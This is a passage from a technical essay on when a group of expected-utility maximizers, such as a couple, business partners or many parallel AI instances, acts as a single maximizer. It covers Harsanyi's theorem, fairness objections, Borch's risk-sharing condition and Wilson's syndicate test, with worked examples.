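# When a group of expected-utility maximizers acts as a single expected-utility maximizer

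## What it means for a group to maximize expected utility

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that chooses as though it gave every outcome a number (the outcome's utility), weighted each number by the outcome's probability, and took the option with the highest total. Economists describe individual people this way, and Dietrich (2021) observes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that they routinely describe households, firms, governments and entire societies the same way, often without modelling the members. But a group's members have their own aims and their own opinions about the facts, so the group may not maximize expected utility even if every member does. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have tried since the 1950s to work out when it does.

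The same question now arises for AI. Developers run many instances of one model at once. An instance is a single running copy, made up of the model's fixed weights and the text in its context. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). By that month, its interactive agents' hours outnumbered its employees' hours six to one (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Forecasts of what such a group will do often treat it as one maximizer with one goal, which is an assumption about groups as well as about the model.

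### A single chooser

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked what an agent's preferences among lotteries must be like for a utility function to describe them. Their answer comes down to four conditions, or axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, it prefers $p$ to $r$ (transitivity). If $q$ lies between $p$ and $r$ in its ranking, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$ (continuity). The remaining axiom, independence, carries most of the weight in what follows: preference between two lotteries does not change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. In symbols, for any lottery $r$ and any $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1,

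$$p \succ q \iff \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \;\succ\; \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r.$$

The argument for independence is that the mixture can be treated as a preliminary draw that leads to $r$ with probability $1-\alpha$. If the draw leads to $r$, the agent gets $r$ whichever option it picked, so only the other branch can give it a reason to prefer one option to the other.

An agent satisfies the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that

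$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \;\ge\; \sum_x q(x)\,u(x).$$

An agent's utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its choices, but it can change which option has the highest total when those utilities are added to another agent's.

Suppose that Ana's utility for receiving $x$ thousand dollars is $\sqrt{x}$. She can have \$36,000 for certain, or a fair coin toss that pays \$100,000 on heads and nothing on tails. The certain sum has utility 6. The toss has expected utility $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 5$, so she takes the certain sum, even though the toss pays \$50,000 on average. Now suppose both options are mixed with an even chance of getting nothing, so that she chooses between a 50% chance of \$36,000 and a 25% chance of \$100,000. The expected utilities are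 now 3 and 2.5, half of what they were, so she still prefers the first option, as independence requires.

Real people do not always choose like Ana. In *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989) mention laboratory and field observations of individuals who depart from the standard axioms. They also grant that violating the independence axiom can be rational for an individual, for instance when a risk takes a long time to resolve. The question here is how a group chooses when its members do satisfy the axioms.

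### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Coins come with agreed probabilities, and oil wells do not. Leonard Savage's version of the theory, from 1954, covers the second sort of case. It starts from states (ways the world might be, such as "oil" and "dry") and acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. If an agent's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there are a utility function $u$ and a probability function $P$ such that the agent prefers the act $f$ to the act $g$ exactly when

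$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;>\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

In subjective expected utility, the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, and an observer infers both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's choices. The counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts does not depend on what happens in states where both acts have the same outcome.

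We can infer Ana's beliefs from her choices. Suppose she can have either \$36,000 for certain or a stake in a well that pays \$100,000 if there is oil and nothing if it is dry. The stake has expected utility $10 \cdot P(\text{oil})$, and the \$36,000 has utility 6. If she prefers the stake, she thinks oil is more than 60% likely, and if she is indifferent, she thinks it is exactly 60% likely.

Inferring Ana's belief from her choices also requires assuming that each outcome has the same utility for her in every state. This assumption matters a good deal once people with different beliefs form a group. Suppose Ana is indifferent. An observer could assign her a probability of 0.3 for oil instead of 0.6 by supposing that every sum of money is worth twice as much to her if there is oil, and four-sevenths as much if the well is dry. Choices depend only on the product of probability and utility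 in each state, and the products are unchanged: $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ and $0.7 \times \tfrac47 = 0.4$. Every act therefore has the same expected utility as before. Savage's representation removes the ambiguity by adopting the assumption. His axioms require only that Ana's ranking of outcomes be the same in every state, and the observer's alternative also meets this requirement because it changes only the scale of her utility. Reading $P$ as her belief therefore rests partly on a convention. When utility does vary with the state, it is called state-dependent, and choices alone do not determine the belief.

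Much of the work on groups uses Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's hybrid framework, in which an act assigns a lottery to each state. An act can therefore involve both given probabilities, as with the coin, and states whose probabilities are not given, as with the well. Dietrich works in this framework and notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's is the special case with a single state.

### What the members agree on

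Without a condition linking the group's ranking to its members' rankings, any ranking could count as the group's. The usual condition is the Pareto principle: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group. Here the options are lotteries or acts, and each member judges them by her own expected utility before the outcomes are known. Economists call this form of the principle *ex ante* Pareto.

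The principle also has an indifference form, under which the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Neither form implies the other. For example, a group could follow every unanimous preference but, when all members are indifferent, prefer the option that comes first in the alphabet, which violates the indifference form. The indifference form is quite demanding because two options that give each member the same expected utility must rank equally for the group, so the group's ranking can depend only on the members' expected utilities.

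Unanimity usually leaves most pairs of options unranked. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981) start from this point in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, a draft about partners who share the payoff of a risky project. They note that each member has a complete ranking but the group may not. The group always has a partial ranking, made up of the preferences all its members share, and they hold that any fuller group ranking must agree with it.

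### Three questions about one couple

"Does this group maximize expected utility?" can mean at least three things, and a single example of Pratt and Zeckhauser's is enough to pull them apart. A couple is planning a vacation. One spouse wants to play tennis in the Bahamas and the other wants to shop in Paris, and each would rather stay at home than take a trip of any length to the other's favorite place. Suppose that their utilities for a one-week trip are these:

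| Option | Tennis player | Shopper | Sum, equal weights | Sum, tennis player's weight tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahamas | 10 | −4 | 6 | 26 |
| Paris | −4 | 10 | 6 | −2 |
| Fair coin toss between the two | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Staying home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Does some expected-utility ranking agree with every unanimous preference?** For this couple, yes. Add the two utilities and rank the options by the sum. Whenever both spouses prefer one option to another, its sum is higher, and the sum is itself a utility function, so the ranking obeys independence. The last column, which multiplies the tennis player's utilities by three before adding, would do equally well, and so would any other pair of positive multipliers. Such multipliers are called welfare weights. (Whether weighted sums are the only candidates is the subject of Harsanyi's theorem of 1955.)

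A group maximizes expected utility if it could hand all its decisions to a dictator who is a coherent expected-utility maximizer, without ever ending up with something that the members would unanimously exchange for an available alternative. Amershi and Stoeckenius explain this condition using a centrally planned economy. It requires only that such a dictator exist. Several dictators with different rankings might qualify, and the group may even have a complete ranking of its own that matches none of theirs.

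**Does the group's actual procedure produce such a ranking?** It may not. Suppose the couple stay home unless both agree to go. The shopper vetoes the Bahamas and the tennis player vetoes Paris. But both accept a coin toss between the two trips, since it gives each of them an expected utility of 3, compared with 0 for staying home. They accept any random draw that gives the Bahamas a chance between two-sevenths and five-sevenths. No utility function for the couple fits these choices, because the expected utility of a draw is an average of the utilities of the two trips. If both trips are worse than home, every draw between them must be worse than home too. Pratt and Zeckhauser remark that the need for unanimous consent is enough to make randomizing attractive in many group decisions, which violates independence.

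Even if a veto shows only that the couple has not agreed to leave, which is a fair description, the couple is still not a single expected-utility maximizer. Under that description, their preferences violate completeness instead of independence, because they have no ranking of home against the Bahamas. The violation also has a practical consequence. If the coin lands on Paris, the tennis player would then rather stay home, and a new vote under the same rule would cancel the trip. The couple benefits from the toss only if they can bind themselves to its result beforehand, which an expected-utility maximizer facing the same options would not need to do.

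So the couple passes the test of existence but fails the test of procedure. The reverse cannot happen to a group whose ranking agrees with its members' unanimous preferences, because if that ranking has the expected-utility form, then a ranking of that form exists. Amershi and Stoeckenius draw the distinction but treat the choice between the two readings as a matter of taste, because their economic analysis comes out essentially the same either way. That seems right for their purposes, but the choice matters to anyone who wants to predict what a group will do, because an observer can infer little about a couple who settle things by veto from the fact that a suitable dictator could exist.

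A group's choices can change with the welfare weights, as the couple's do. Paris ranks above staying home with equal weights (6 against 0) but below it when the tennis player's weight is tripled (−2 against 0). What counts as "equal" depends on the units of each spouse's utility, since tripling all of the tennis player's utilities has the same effect on the sum as tripling the weight, yet changes none of that spouse's own choices.

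Pratt and Zeckhauser open with three medium-sized oil companies that have the chance to buy a major lease, and ask whether the companies must agree on how to split the drilling costs and the revenue before they can decide whether to buy. The more weight a company's welfare has, the more favorable its share. A very risky lease may be a poor purchase if the most cautious company will receive most of the earnings, but a good one if the boldest company will. When the choice of project does not depend on the weights, the companies can buy the lease before they agree on shares. This is a large advantage, since partners nearly always squabble over shares and many opportunities do not last. Pratt and Zeckhauser's only assumption about the bargaining is that the partners do not settle for an outcome that all of them could improve on.

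A group can have a coherent procedure even if its choices depend on the weights. If the couple always ranks vacations by the last column of the table, they act as a single expected-utility maximizer. But an outsider who knew both spouses' utilities would also need to know the weights to predict whether they would choose Paris over staying home.

### "As if"

The claim that a group acts as if it were one maximizer is only about its choices. The function $\sqrt{x}$ can describe Ana's choices even if she never calculates a square root, and a group can fit the claim without a shared mind, a shared goal or a member who holds the group's utilities. For example, the couple that adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent between the two trips, although neither spouse is, since each would be delighted with one trip and dislike the other. Amershi and Stoeckenius likewise model only the group's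 choice among joint projects as that of an individual.

A common purpose does not guarantee coherent choices. Two spouses who both want "a good vacation for the two of us" could still use the veto rule and make the same choices as the couple above.

Dietrich separates two easily confused ways of explaining a group's behavior. One treats the group (or a person acting for it) as the only actor and explains its attitudes as a combination of the members' attitudes. The other treats every member as an actor and explains their cooperation by each member's own reasons, as game theory does. The claim that a group maximizes expected utility belongs to the first kind of account, and it can be true whatever explains the members' cooperation. Dietrich also notes that economists normally expect a rational agent to have an expected-utility ranking at each moment and to revise it by Bayes' rule, the standard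 formula for updating probabilities, when it learns something. A group can have such a ranking at each moment and still revise it in some other way.

The claim that a group maximizes expected utility is too easy to satisfy if the observer can define outcomes however he likes. If he counts "Paris after a fair toss" and "Paris without a toss" as different outcomes, he can fit an expected-utility formula to the veto-using couple by giving both trips a high utility when they follow a toss and a low one when they don't. That description may be correct if the spouses care about fairness for its own sake, but then the table should have included fairness in their individual utilities. If they don't care about it, the new outcomes only fit choices the observer has already seen, and he can't use them to predict that the couple would accept a 60–40 draw and refuse a 90–10 one. The claim has content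 when the observer fixes the outcomes in advance and uses one utility function and one set of probabilities for a whole range of choices, including ones the group has yet to make.

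## Harsanyi's theorem (1955): members who share beliefs

Adding the two spouses' utilities gave a ranking that obeys independence and agrees with every preference the spouses share. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi proved that a group has essentially no other way to do both. Economists at the time largely followed Abram Bergson, who held that a social welfare function (a formula that ranks situations for a society) could take any form that fit its author's values, as long as it counted a gain for one person as an improvement when nobody else lost. The formula could add people's utilities, multiply them or favor the worst-off. Harsanyi showed that very few of these forms remain possible if the society must also rank lotteries by expected utility.

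### The premises

The theorem concerns a group of $n$ members and a set of lotteries over outcomes. It has three premises, which Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists separately:

1. Each member's preferences among the lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's preferences among the same lotteries satisfy them too.
3. The group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is.

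By the first two premises, each member has a utility function $u_i$ and the group has a utility function $v$. The conclusion is that there are numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and $c$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

$$v(x) = w_1 u_1(x) + \dots + w_n u_n(x) + c.$$

The constant $c$ raises every option equally and affects no choice. The numbers $w_i$ are the welfare weights.

The probabilities come with the lotteries, so the members have nothing to disagree about. The argument also covers oil wells if all members think oil equally likely. Two acts that offer the same chances of the same outcomes are then equally good for every member, and the third premise makes them equally good for the group. (With differing beliefs the theorem does not extend well to Savage's framework, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasize.)

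The third premise is stronger than it looks. Suppose the couple from the last section could also spend a weekend at a nearby lake, which each spouse values at 3. Each spouse also values the coin toss between the Bahamas and Paris at 3, so both are indifferent between the lake and the toss. The premise then requires the couple to be indifferent too, so its utility for the lake must be exactly halfway between its utilities for the two trips. A couple that preferred the lake because of a family tradition neither spouse cared about would violate the premise. Hänni thinks some groups may have preferences that they don't hold on behalf of their members, and suspects that this is true of a human mind viewed as a group of smaller agents.

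### The proof

Write $U_i(p)$ for member $i$'s expected utility from the lottery $p$, and $V(p)$ for the group's. The proof has two steps.

The first step follows directly from the third premise. If $p$ and $q$ give every member the same expected utility, then $V(p) = V(q)$, so there is a function $F$ with

$$V(p) = F\big(U_1(p), \dots, U_n(p)\big).$$

The second step shows that $F$ is a weighted sum plus a constant. Mix $p$ and $q$ with probabilities $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Each member's expected utility from the mixture is the average $\alpha U_i(p) + (1-\alpha) U_i(q)$. The group also maximizes expected utility, so its own figure is $\alpha V(p) + (1-\alpha) V(q)$. Hence, for any two attainable lists of utilities $a$ and $b$,

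$$F(\alpha a + (1-\alpha) b) = \alpha F(a) + (1-\alpha) F(b).$$

Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. With two members it is easy to see why. Choose the scales so that some option gives both members 0 and the group 0 as well, and compare two fair coin tosses. The first toss gives the members either $(a, b)$ or $(0, 0)$. The second gives them either $(a, 0)$ or $(0, b)$. Both tosses are worth $a/2$ to the first member and $b/2$ to the second, so the group must be indifferent between them:

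$$\tfrac12 F(a,b) + \tfrac12 F(0,0) = \tfrac12 F(a,0) + \tfrac12 F(0,b).$$

Since $F(0,0) = 0$, it follows that $F(a,b) = F(a,0) + F(0,b)$. The averaging property also makes $F(a,0)$ proportional to $a$ and $F(0,b)$ proportional to $b$, so $F(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b$.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build their two-person proof on this comparison of two coin tosses. In the first toss, the two members do well or badly together, and in the second, one does well exactly when the other does badly. Each member considers only her own chances, which are the same in both tosses, so she is indifferent between them. A group that is indifferent whenever all its members are must then be indifferent too, so its preferences can't depend on how the members' outcomes are correlated. They would depend on this if the group multiplied its members' utilities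 or favored whoever is worst off.

The comparison of tosses needs options that benefit one member and leave the other no better or worse off. Harsanyi's proof relied on an assumption of this kind, but d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, credit later authors with showing that the theorem holds without it. Hänni proves the theorem without this assumption for a finite set of outcomes. He treats each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If the group's list were not a weighted sum of the members' lists plus a constant, some small shift of probability between outcomes would leave every member's expected utility unchanged but alter the group's. All the members would then be indifferent to the shift while the group was not, which contradicts the third premise.

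### The group's rationality is a premise

The second step of the proof requires the group itself to average over the branches of a lottery. A group may not do this even if every member does. In the couple with the veto rule, for instance, both spouses are expected-utility maximizers, but the couple has no utility function to which the theorem could apply. Majority voting can violate a different axiom, transitivity. Suppose that three friends rank three restaurants in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle, even though the vote always follows a unanimous preference.

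Harsanyi had a reason to grant the second premise, but that reason does not carry over to groups. By "social" preferences he meant one individual's value judgments about social welfare. If Ana tries to judge what is best for everyone, it is natural to hold her to the standards of consistency she meets in her own affairs. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994), a study of how much the theorem proves, quotes Harsanyi calling its philosophical assumptions "almost trivial". But Hänni's list of possible applications includes a family deciding for its members, the European Union deciding for its member states and an AI agent acting in the interest of a collection of humans. For the first two, the second premise is a claim about how a body with many members reaches its decisions, and it may well be false. For the AI agent, it depends on whether somebody has built the agent to satisfy it.

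The theorem narrows down what a group could be maximizing if it acts as a single maximizer, but it can't establish that the group does. If an observer knows that a family ranks lotteries consistently and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, the observer can conclude that the family's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

### Positive, zero and negative weights

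The three premises allow negative weights. As Hänni points out, a group that maximizes *minus* the sum of its members' utilities also satisfies them. If the couple did so, it would assign 0 to staying home and −6 to each trip. It would stay home when offered either trip, as the couple with the veto does, and because it obeys independence it would also refuse the toss, which both spouses want. To exclude such a group, one has to ask it to follow its members' preferences as well as their indifference. Mongin shows how the weights depend on what one asks:

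| What the group does | Weights |
|---|---|
| It is indifferent whenever every member is | Of any sign |
| It ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$ whenever every member does | None negative |
| It also prefers $p$ if at least one of those members strictly prefers it | All positive |

Harsanyi knew of the gap and remarked in a note that a formal guarantee against negative weights takes one more postulate.

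The simplest form of the Pareto principle, that the group prefers whatever every member strictly prefers, falls between the last two rows. If the members share at least one strict preference, this principle rules out negative weights but allows some to be zero. For example, a couple that always did what the tennis player wanted would have weights of 1 and 0. The couple would still be a coherent maximizer and would never act against a preference that both spouses held.

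### How little fixes the weights

The premises restrict only the signs of the weights. If the couple has fixed weights, an outsider who knows both spouses' utilities can work out the ratio between them from one well-chosen pair of options that the couple finds equally good. Suppose the couple finds Paris exactly as good as staying home. Paris is worth −4 to the tennis player and 10 to the shopper, so $-4w_1 + 10w_2 = 0$, and the tennis player has 2.5 times the shopper's weight. The outsider can then predict all the couple's other choices.

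But the ratio of 2.5 holds only for these units. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can always choose the members' utility scales so that they already include the weights. If the outsider multiplies the tennis player's utilities by 2.5, the two members have equal weights.

The weights are not always unique, even when the scales are fixed. If both spouses loved tennis and had the same utility function, weights of 1 and 1 would give the same choices as 2 and 0, or even 3 and −1. D'Aspremont and Mongin report that the weights are unique up to a common factor if, for each member, there is some pair of lotteries between which that member has a preference and all the others are indifferent.

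Harsanyi's theorem also assumes one fixed set of preferences. Amartya Sen objected that the weights may therefore depend on the utility functions they are supposed to combine. If the shopper takes up tennis, Harsanyi's premises apply to the new preferences and again yield a weighted sum, but the weights may be different. Mongin gives a version that covers all possible utility functions at once. He adds the condition that if every member's utilities for two options stay the same, the group's ranking of those options stays the same, even if members' utilities for other options change. The same weights then apply whatever utility functions the members have. D'Aspremont and Mongin get equal weights by adding the condition that the group must be indifferent when members swap utility levels.

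These extra conditions refer to utility numbers, not just preferences, so somebody must already have chosen the scales, which preferences alone don't determine. Suppose a rule with fixed weights had to give the same ranking however one scaled each spouse's utilities. Scaling up the tennis player's utilities can push Paris below staying home, and scaling up the shopper's can push the Bahamas below it, so the rule would have to follow one spouse and give the other no weight. Harsanyi accepted that the weights would reflect the value judgments of whoever was comparing people's utilities, except to the extent that such comparisons could have an objective basis.

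### Efficient choices with changing weights

Weighted sums also arise in groups that have no utility function. An option is efficient if no available alternative is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. If the group can also choose lotteries over its options, every efficient option maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights.

The argument for the couple can be shown on a graph, with the tennis player's utility on the horizontal axis and the shopper's on the vertical. Staying home is the point (0, 0), the Bahamas is (10, −4) and Paris is (−4, 10), and lotteries among the three fill in the triangle between them. For any efficient point, the points that are better for both spouses lie above it and to its right, and none is in the triangle. Because both regions are convex, a straight line through the efficient point can separate the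 triangle from the better points. The line's slope gives the weights. With more members the line becomes a plane, but the reasoning is the same. Pratt and Zeckhauser apply the result to partners who divide a risky payoff, and add that varying the weights traces out every efficient division.

The couple's efficient points lie on the edge that joins the two trips, where the utilities add up to 6. Home is not efficient, because the toss is better for both spouses, and no weights would select it. For weights $a$ and $b$, the Bahamas scores $10a - 4b$ and Paris scores $-4a + 10b$. These scores add up to $6(a+b)$, so at least one trip must score above zero, which is home's score. If the couple could not randomize, staying home would be efficient, because each trip is worse than home for one spouse, but it would still maximize no weighted sum.

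This result resembles Harsanyi's but is much weaker, because it supplies weights for only one decision at a time. Suppose a travel agent will have one package left, equally likely to be for the Bahamas or Paris, and the couple decides after hearing which. Under the veto rule they stay home in either case, and each refusal is efficient on its own. If only the Bahamas is on offer, any chance of going would make the shopper worse off, and staying home maximizes a weighted sum in which the shopper's weight is more than 2.5 times the tennis player's. If only Paris is on offer, the same is true with the spouses' roles reversed. Yet before the agent calls, both spouses would prefer a policy of taking whichever package turns up, which is worth 3 to each of them, to their actual policy, which is worth 0.

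A couple with fixed equal weights takes either package, because the spouses' utilities sum to 6 for each trip and 0 for staying home, and each spouse gets the expected utility of 3. No couple with fixed positive weights would turn down both. Finding that each of a group's decisions is efficient on its own therefore doesn't show that the group is a single maximizer. An observer would also need to find one set of weights that accounts for all the decisions.

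A weighted sum can leave a member worse off than if the group had reached no agreement, as a commenter points out on *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an informal exposition on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the package is for the Bahamas, for example, the equal-weights couple goes, and the shopper ends up at −4 when she could have been at home. A group whose members can leave at any time will find it hard to keep its weights fixed.

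### Fairness and the coin

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a fair group might not want to satisfy the second premise. With equal weights the Bahamas, Paris and the toss all total 6, so the couple is indifferent among the three. But the toss gives each spouse a chance of the trip they want, whereas simply announcing Paris gives the tennis player none, and one might well think the toss better for that reason. Independence forbids this. If the couple is indifferent between the Bahamas and Paris, it must remain indifferent after mixing each of them half and half with Paris. The first mixture is the toss and the second is Paris for certain. Diamond was willing to accept independence for an individual, who may care only about how things turn out. He rejected it for a society, which may also care how it arrives at an outcome. (Scott Garrabrant and Richard Ngo, who work on the theory of AI agents,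 later rejected independence for groups too.)

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that people should hold themselves to higher standards of rationality when deciding for others than in their private affairs. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he still counted the sure-thing principle among the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". Taken alone, this claim mostly restates his disagreement with Diamond, who had objected that the principle is less compelling for societies than for individuals.

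One can defend independence by counting "Paris after a fair toss" and "Paris by decree" as different outcomes, with the first better for the couple. The group then satisfies the second premise. But if the spouses don't care about the difference, both are indifferent between the two outcomes while the couple is not, which violates the third premise. Diamond's preference therefore conflicts with Harsanyi's premises only where the group values fairness more than its members do. Such a group may be admirable, but it either fails to maximize expected utility or maximizes something other than a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

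A concern for equal results conflicts with a different assumption of the theorem, the Pareto condition. Suppose that the couple's utility for an outcome is the utility of whichever spouse is worse off: 3 for the lake, 0 for home and −4 for either trip. A couple that maximizes the expected value of this number obeys independence and is a single expected-utility maximizer. But it prefers the lake to the toss, though both spouses are indifferent between them, and it prefers staying home to the toss, though both spouses prefer the toss. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who thinks equality of well-being is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions that apply before the outcome is known. A group can thus maximize expected utility even if its utility is not a weighted sum of its members' utilities,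 but it will sometimes overrule all of them.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of individual welfare. Sen replied that the utilities in the theorem come from choices among lotteries, and that nothing in the premises makes them measure how well off anyone is. John Weymark added that even the addition is a matter of notation. Suppose that an observer represents each spouse's preferences by $e^{U_i}$ instead of $U_i$. The new numbers rank all lotteries in the same order as the old ones. The group's ranking, written in the new numbers, is now a product:

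$$e^{\,w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2} = \left(e^{U_1}\right)^{w_1} \left(e^{U_2}\right)^{w_2}.$$

Weymark's point does not affect how a group chooses. The couple takes the same trips, and its choices obey independence, whether an observer describes it as maximizing the sum or the product.

Sen's point matters to anyone designing a group's rule to treat the members fairly, because they need to know what the numbers measure before setting the weights. Harsanyi has defenders on this point. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, imagine an observer who already ranks riskless situations by adding up people's welfare. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that if this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, the observer's welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Greaves argues that before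 decision theory the word "well-being" did not pick out one exact scale, so Harsanyi was free to propose one. Neither defense settles the weights, so a couple who accepted either would still have to decide how much each spouse's vacation counts. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they do not derive equal weights, and Greaves sets aside comparisons between people.

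## Partners who share risk (1962–2025)

The couple planning a vacation could not divide a trip to Paris between them, but business partners can usually divide a project's payoff in any proportions they like. They may therefore disagree about the shares even when they agree about the project. They can also bet with each other when they disagree about the facts. If they are drilling for oil, for example, their contract can give one partner more if there is oil and the other more if the well is dry. Economists use the word syndicate for a group that chooses a risky project together and shares the payoff.

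The theory began with insurance companies that pass parts of their risks to one another. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, found that if each company trades at given prices, the market will not in general reach an efficient distribution of risk, so the companies have to negotiate. Borch also derived a condition that every efficient agreement between the companies must meet, and later work on syndicates starts from it.

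### Borch's condition

Suppose member $i$ has a utility function $u_i$ for money and thinks state $s$ has probability $f_i(s)$. The group will have $x$ to divide in state $s$, and member $i$ will get $z_i$ of it. Write $\lambda_i$ for the welfare weights, since $w$ will soon stand for wealth. As in the last section, an efficient division maximizes a weighted sum of expected utilities, here

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \sum_s f_i(s)\,u_i(z_i(s)),$$

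and the shares in each state must add up to $x$. The partners can't move money from one state to another, so they can look for the best division in each state separately. Taking a dollar from one member in state $s$ lowers the sum by about $\lambda_i f_i(s) u_i'(z_i)$, where $u_i'$ is marginal utility (the utility of one more dollar). Giving the dollar to another member raises the sum by the same expression for that member. At the best division no such transfer helps, so the expression must be equal for everyone:

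$$\lambda_i\, f_i(s)\, u_i'(z_i) = \mu(x,s) \quad \text{for every member } i.$$

The common multiplier $\mu(x,s)$ is the amount that one more dollar in state $s$ adds to the weighted sum.

If the members share their beliefs, the probabilities cancel, and each member's share depends only on the total. A group with fixed weights then always has a utility function, which is the largest weighted sum, $\sum_i \lambda_i u_i(z_i)$, that the group can get by dividing a total $x$ among its members. Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, go through this construction and stress that it depends on the shared belief. When beliefs differ, the efficient shares also depend on the state, which amounts to a side bet between the members.

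### Wilson's test

Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, asked when a syndicate whose members all satisfy Savage's axioms can itself be modelled as one such individual. The multiplier supplies the answer. An individual with utility $U$ and probabilities $P$ values one more dollar in state $s$ at $P(s)\,U'(x)$, which is a number that depends on the state times a number that depends on the payoff. The group therefore acts as one individual, for the given weights, exactly when its multiplier splits in the same way:

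$$\mu(x,s) = \theta(x)\,\varphi(s).$$

The group's marginal utility is then $\theta$, and its beliefs are $\varphi$, rescaled so that they sum to one.

Amershi and Stoeckenius work out one pair of partners who pass this test and another pair who fail it. Let $s$ be a number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a tract of land that has oil under it. Ben thinks all values of $s$ equally likely, so his probability density (the curve whose area over a range gives the chance of that range) is 1 everywhere. Carla's density is $2s$, so she expects more oil. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance that more than half the tract has oil, and Carla thinks there is a 75% chance. Both have the utility function $\ln x$, whose marginal utility is $1/x$. With equal weights, Borch's condition is

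$$\frac{1}{z_B} = \frac{2s}{z_C} = \mu(x,s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_B = \frac{x}{1+2s},\quad z_C = \frac{2s\,x}{1+2s},\quad \mu = \frac{1+2s}{x}.$$

Ben gets two-thirds of the money if a quarter of the tract has oil, half the money if half the tract does, and a third if all of it does. The multiplier equals $\tfrac{2}{x}$ times $\tfrac12 + s$, so the pair acts as one individual with utility $2\ln x$ and density $\tfrac12+s$. This density is the average of Ben's and Carla's densities, and it implies a 62.5% chance that more than half the tract has oil.

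Now replace Carla with Ana, who has the same density $2s$ but the utility function $\sqrt{x}$. Borch's condition becomes $1/z_B = s/\sqrt{z_A}$. Solving it gives these values of the multiplier:

| Payoff | $s=\tfrac12$ | $s=1$ | Value at $s=1$ relative to $s=\tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.683 | 1.000 | 1.46 |
| 6 | 0.304 | 0.500 | 1.65 |

For a single individual, the two numbers in the last column would be the same, because the utility part would cancel and leave only the relative likelihood of the two states. They differ here because the side bet changes each partner's share of the money, so no combination of a utility function and beliefs fits the pair. If $s$ is close to 0, Ana considers the outcome nearly impossible and has signed away almost all of her share in it, so the pair is as cautious as Ben. If $s$ is 1, she holds half of a payoff of 2 and two-thirds of a payoff of 6,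 and the pair is bolder. Both partners are consistent, and so is their contract, but an observer would have to conclude that the pair's taste for risk changes with the amount of oil.

Wilson claimed that when beliefs differ, a group acts as one individual if and only if each member's share in each state is a straight-line (linear) function of the payoff. Ben and Carla share in this way, but Ben and Ana don't. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected the claim by showing that linear sharing is sufficient but not necessary. Their draft has a counterexample with three members. If Ben's and Carla's utilities are halved, the pair acts as one individual with utility $\ln x$ and density $\tfrac12+s$. The third member, Ana, has utility $2\sqrt{x}$ and the same density as the pair. Because she and the pair share a belief, they combine into one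 individual even though their utilities have different shapes. Ana gets 1, 4 and 9 out of payoffs of 2, 6 and 12, so her share is not a linear function of the payoff.

The trio stops acting as an individual if Ben's weight rises relative to Carla's, because the pair's density then moves toward his and no longer matches Ana's. A syndicate can ordinarily offer a prospective partner a prospectus listing one joint utility function and one joint belief. Carla and Ana can't do this if they are recruiting Ben, because the two of them do not form an individual without him, so he has to know the utilities and beliefs of both. Amershi and Stoeckenius show that linear sharing is necessary if a syndicate is to be divisible into smaller syndicates in every possible way, and also if the group is to act as one individual whatever its members believe.

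### When partners can choose before they divide

Wilson's test holds the welfare weights fixed. This suits partners who have already signed a contract dividing every possible payoff, but the three oil companies from the first section must decide on a lease before they settle their shares. Pratt and Zeckhauser determine which groups can make such decisions without knowing the weights, starting with groups whose members agree on the probabilities.

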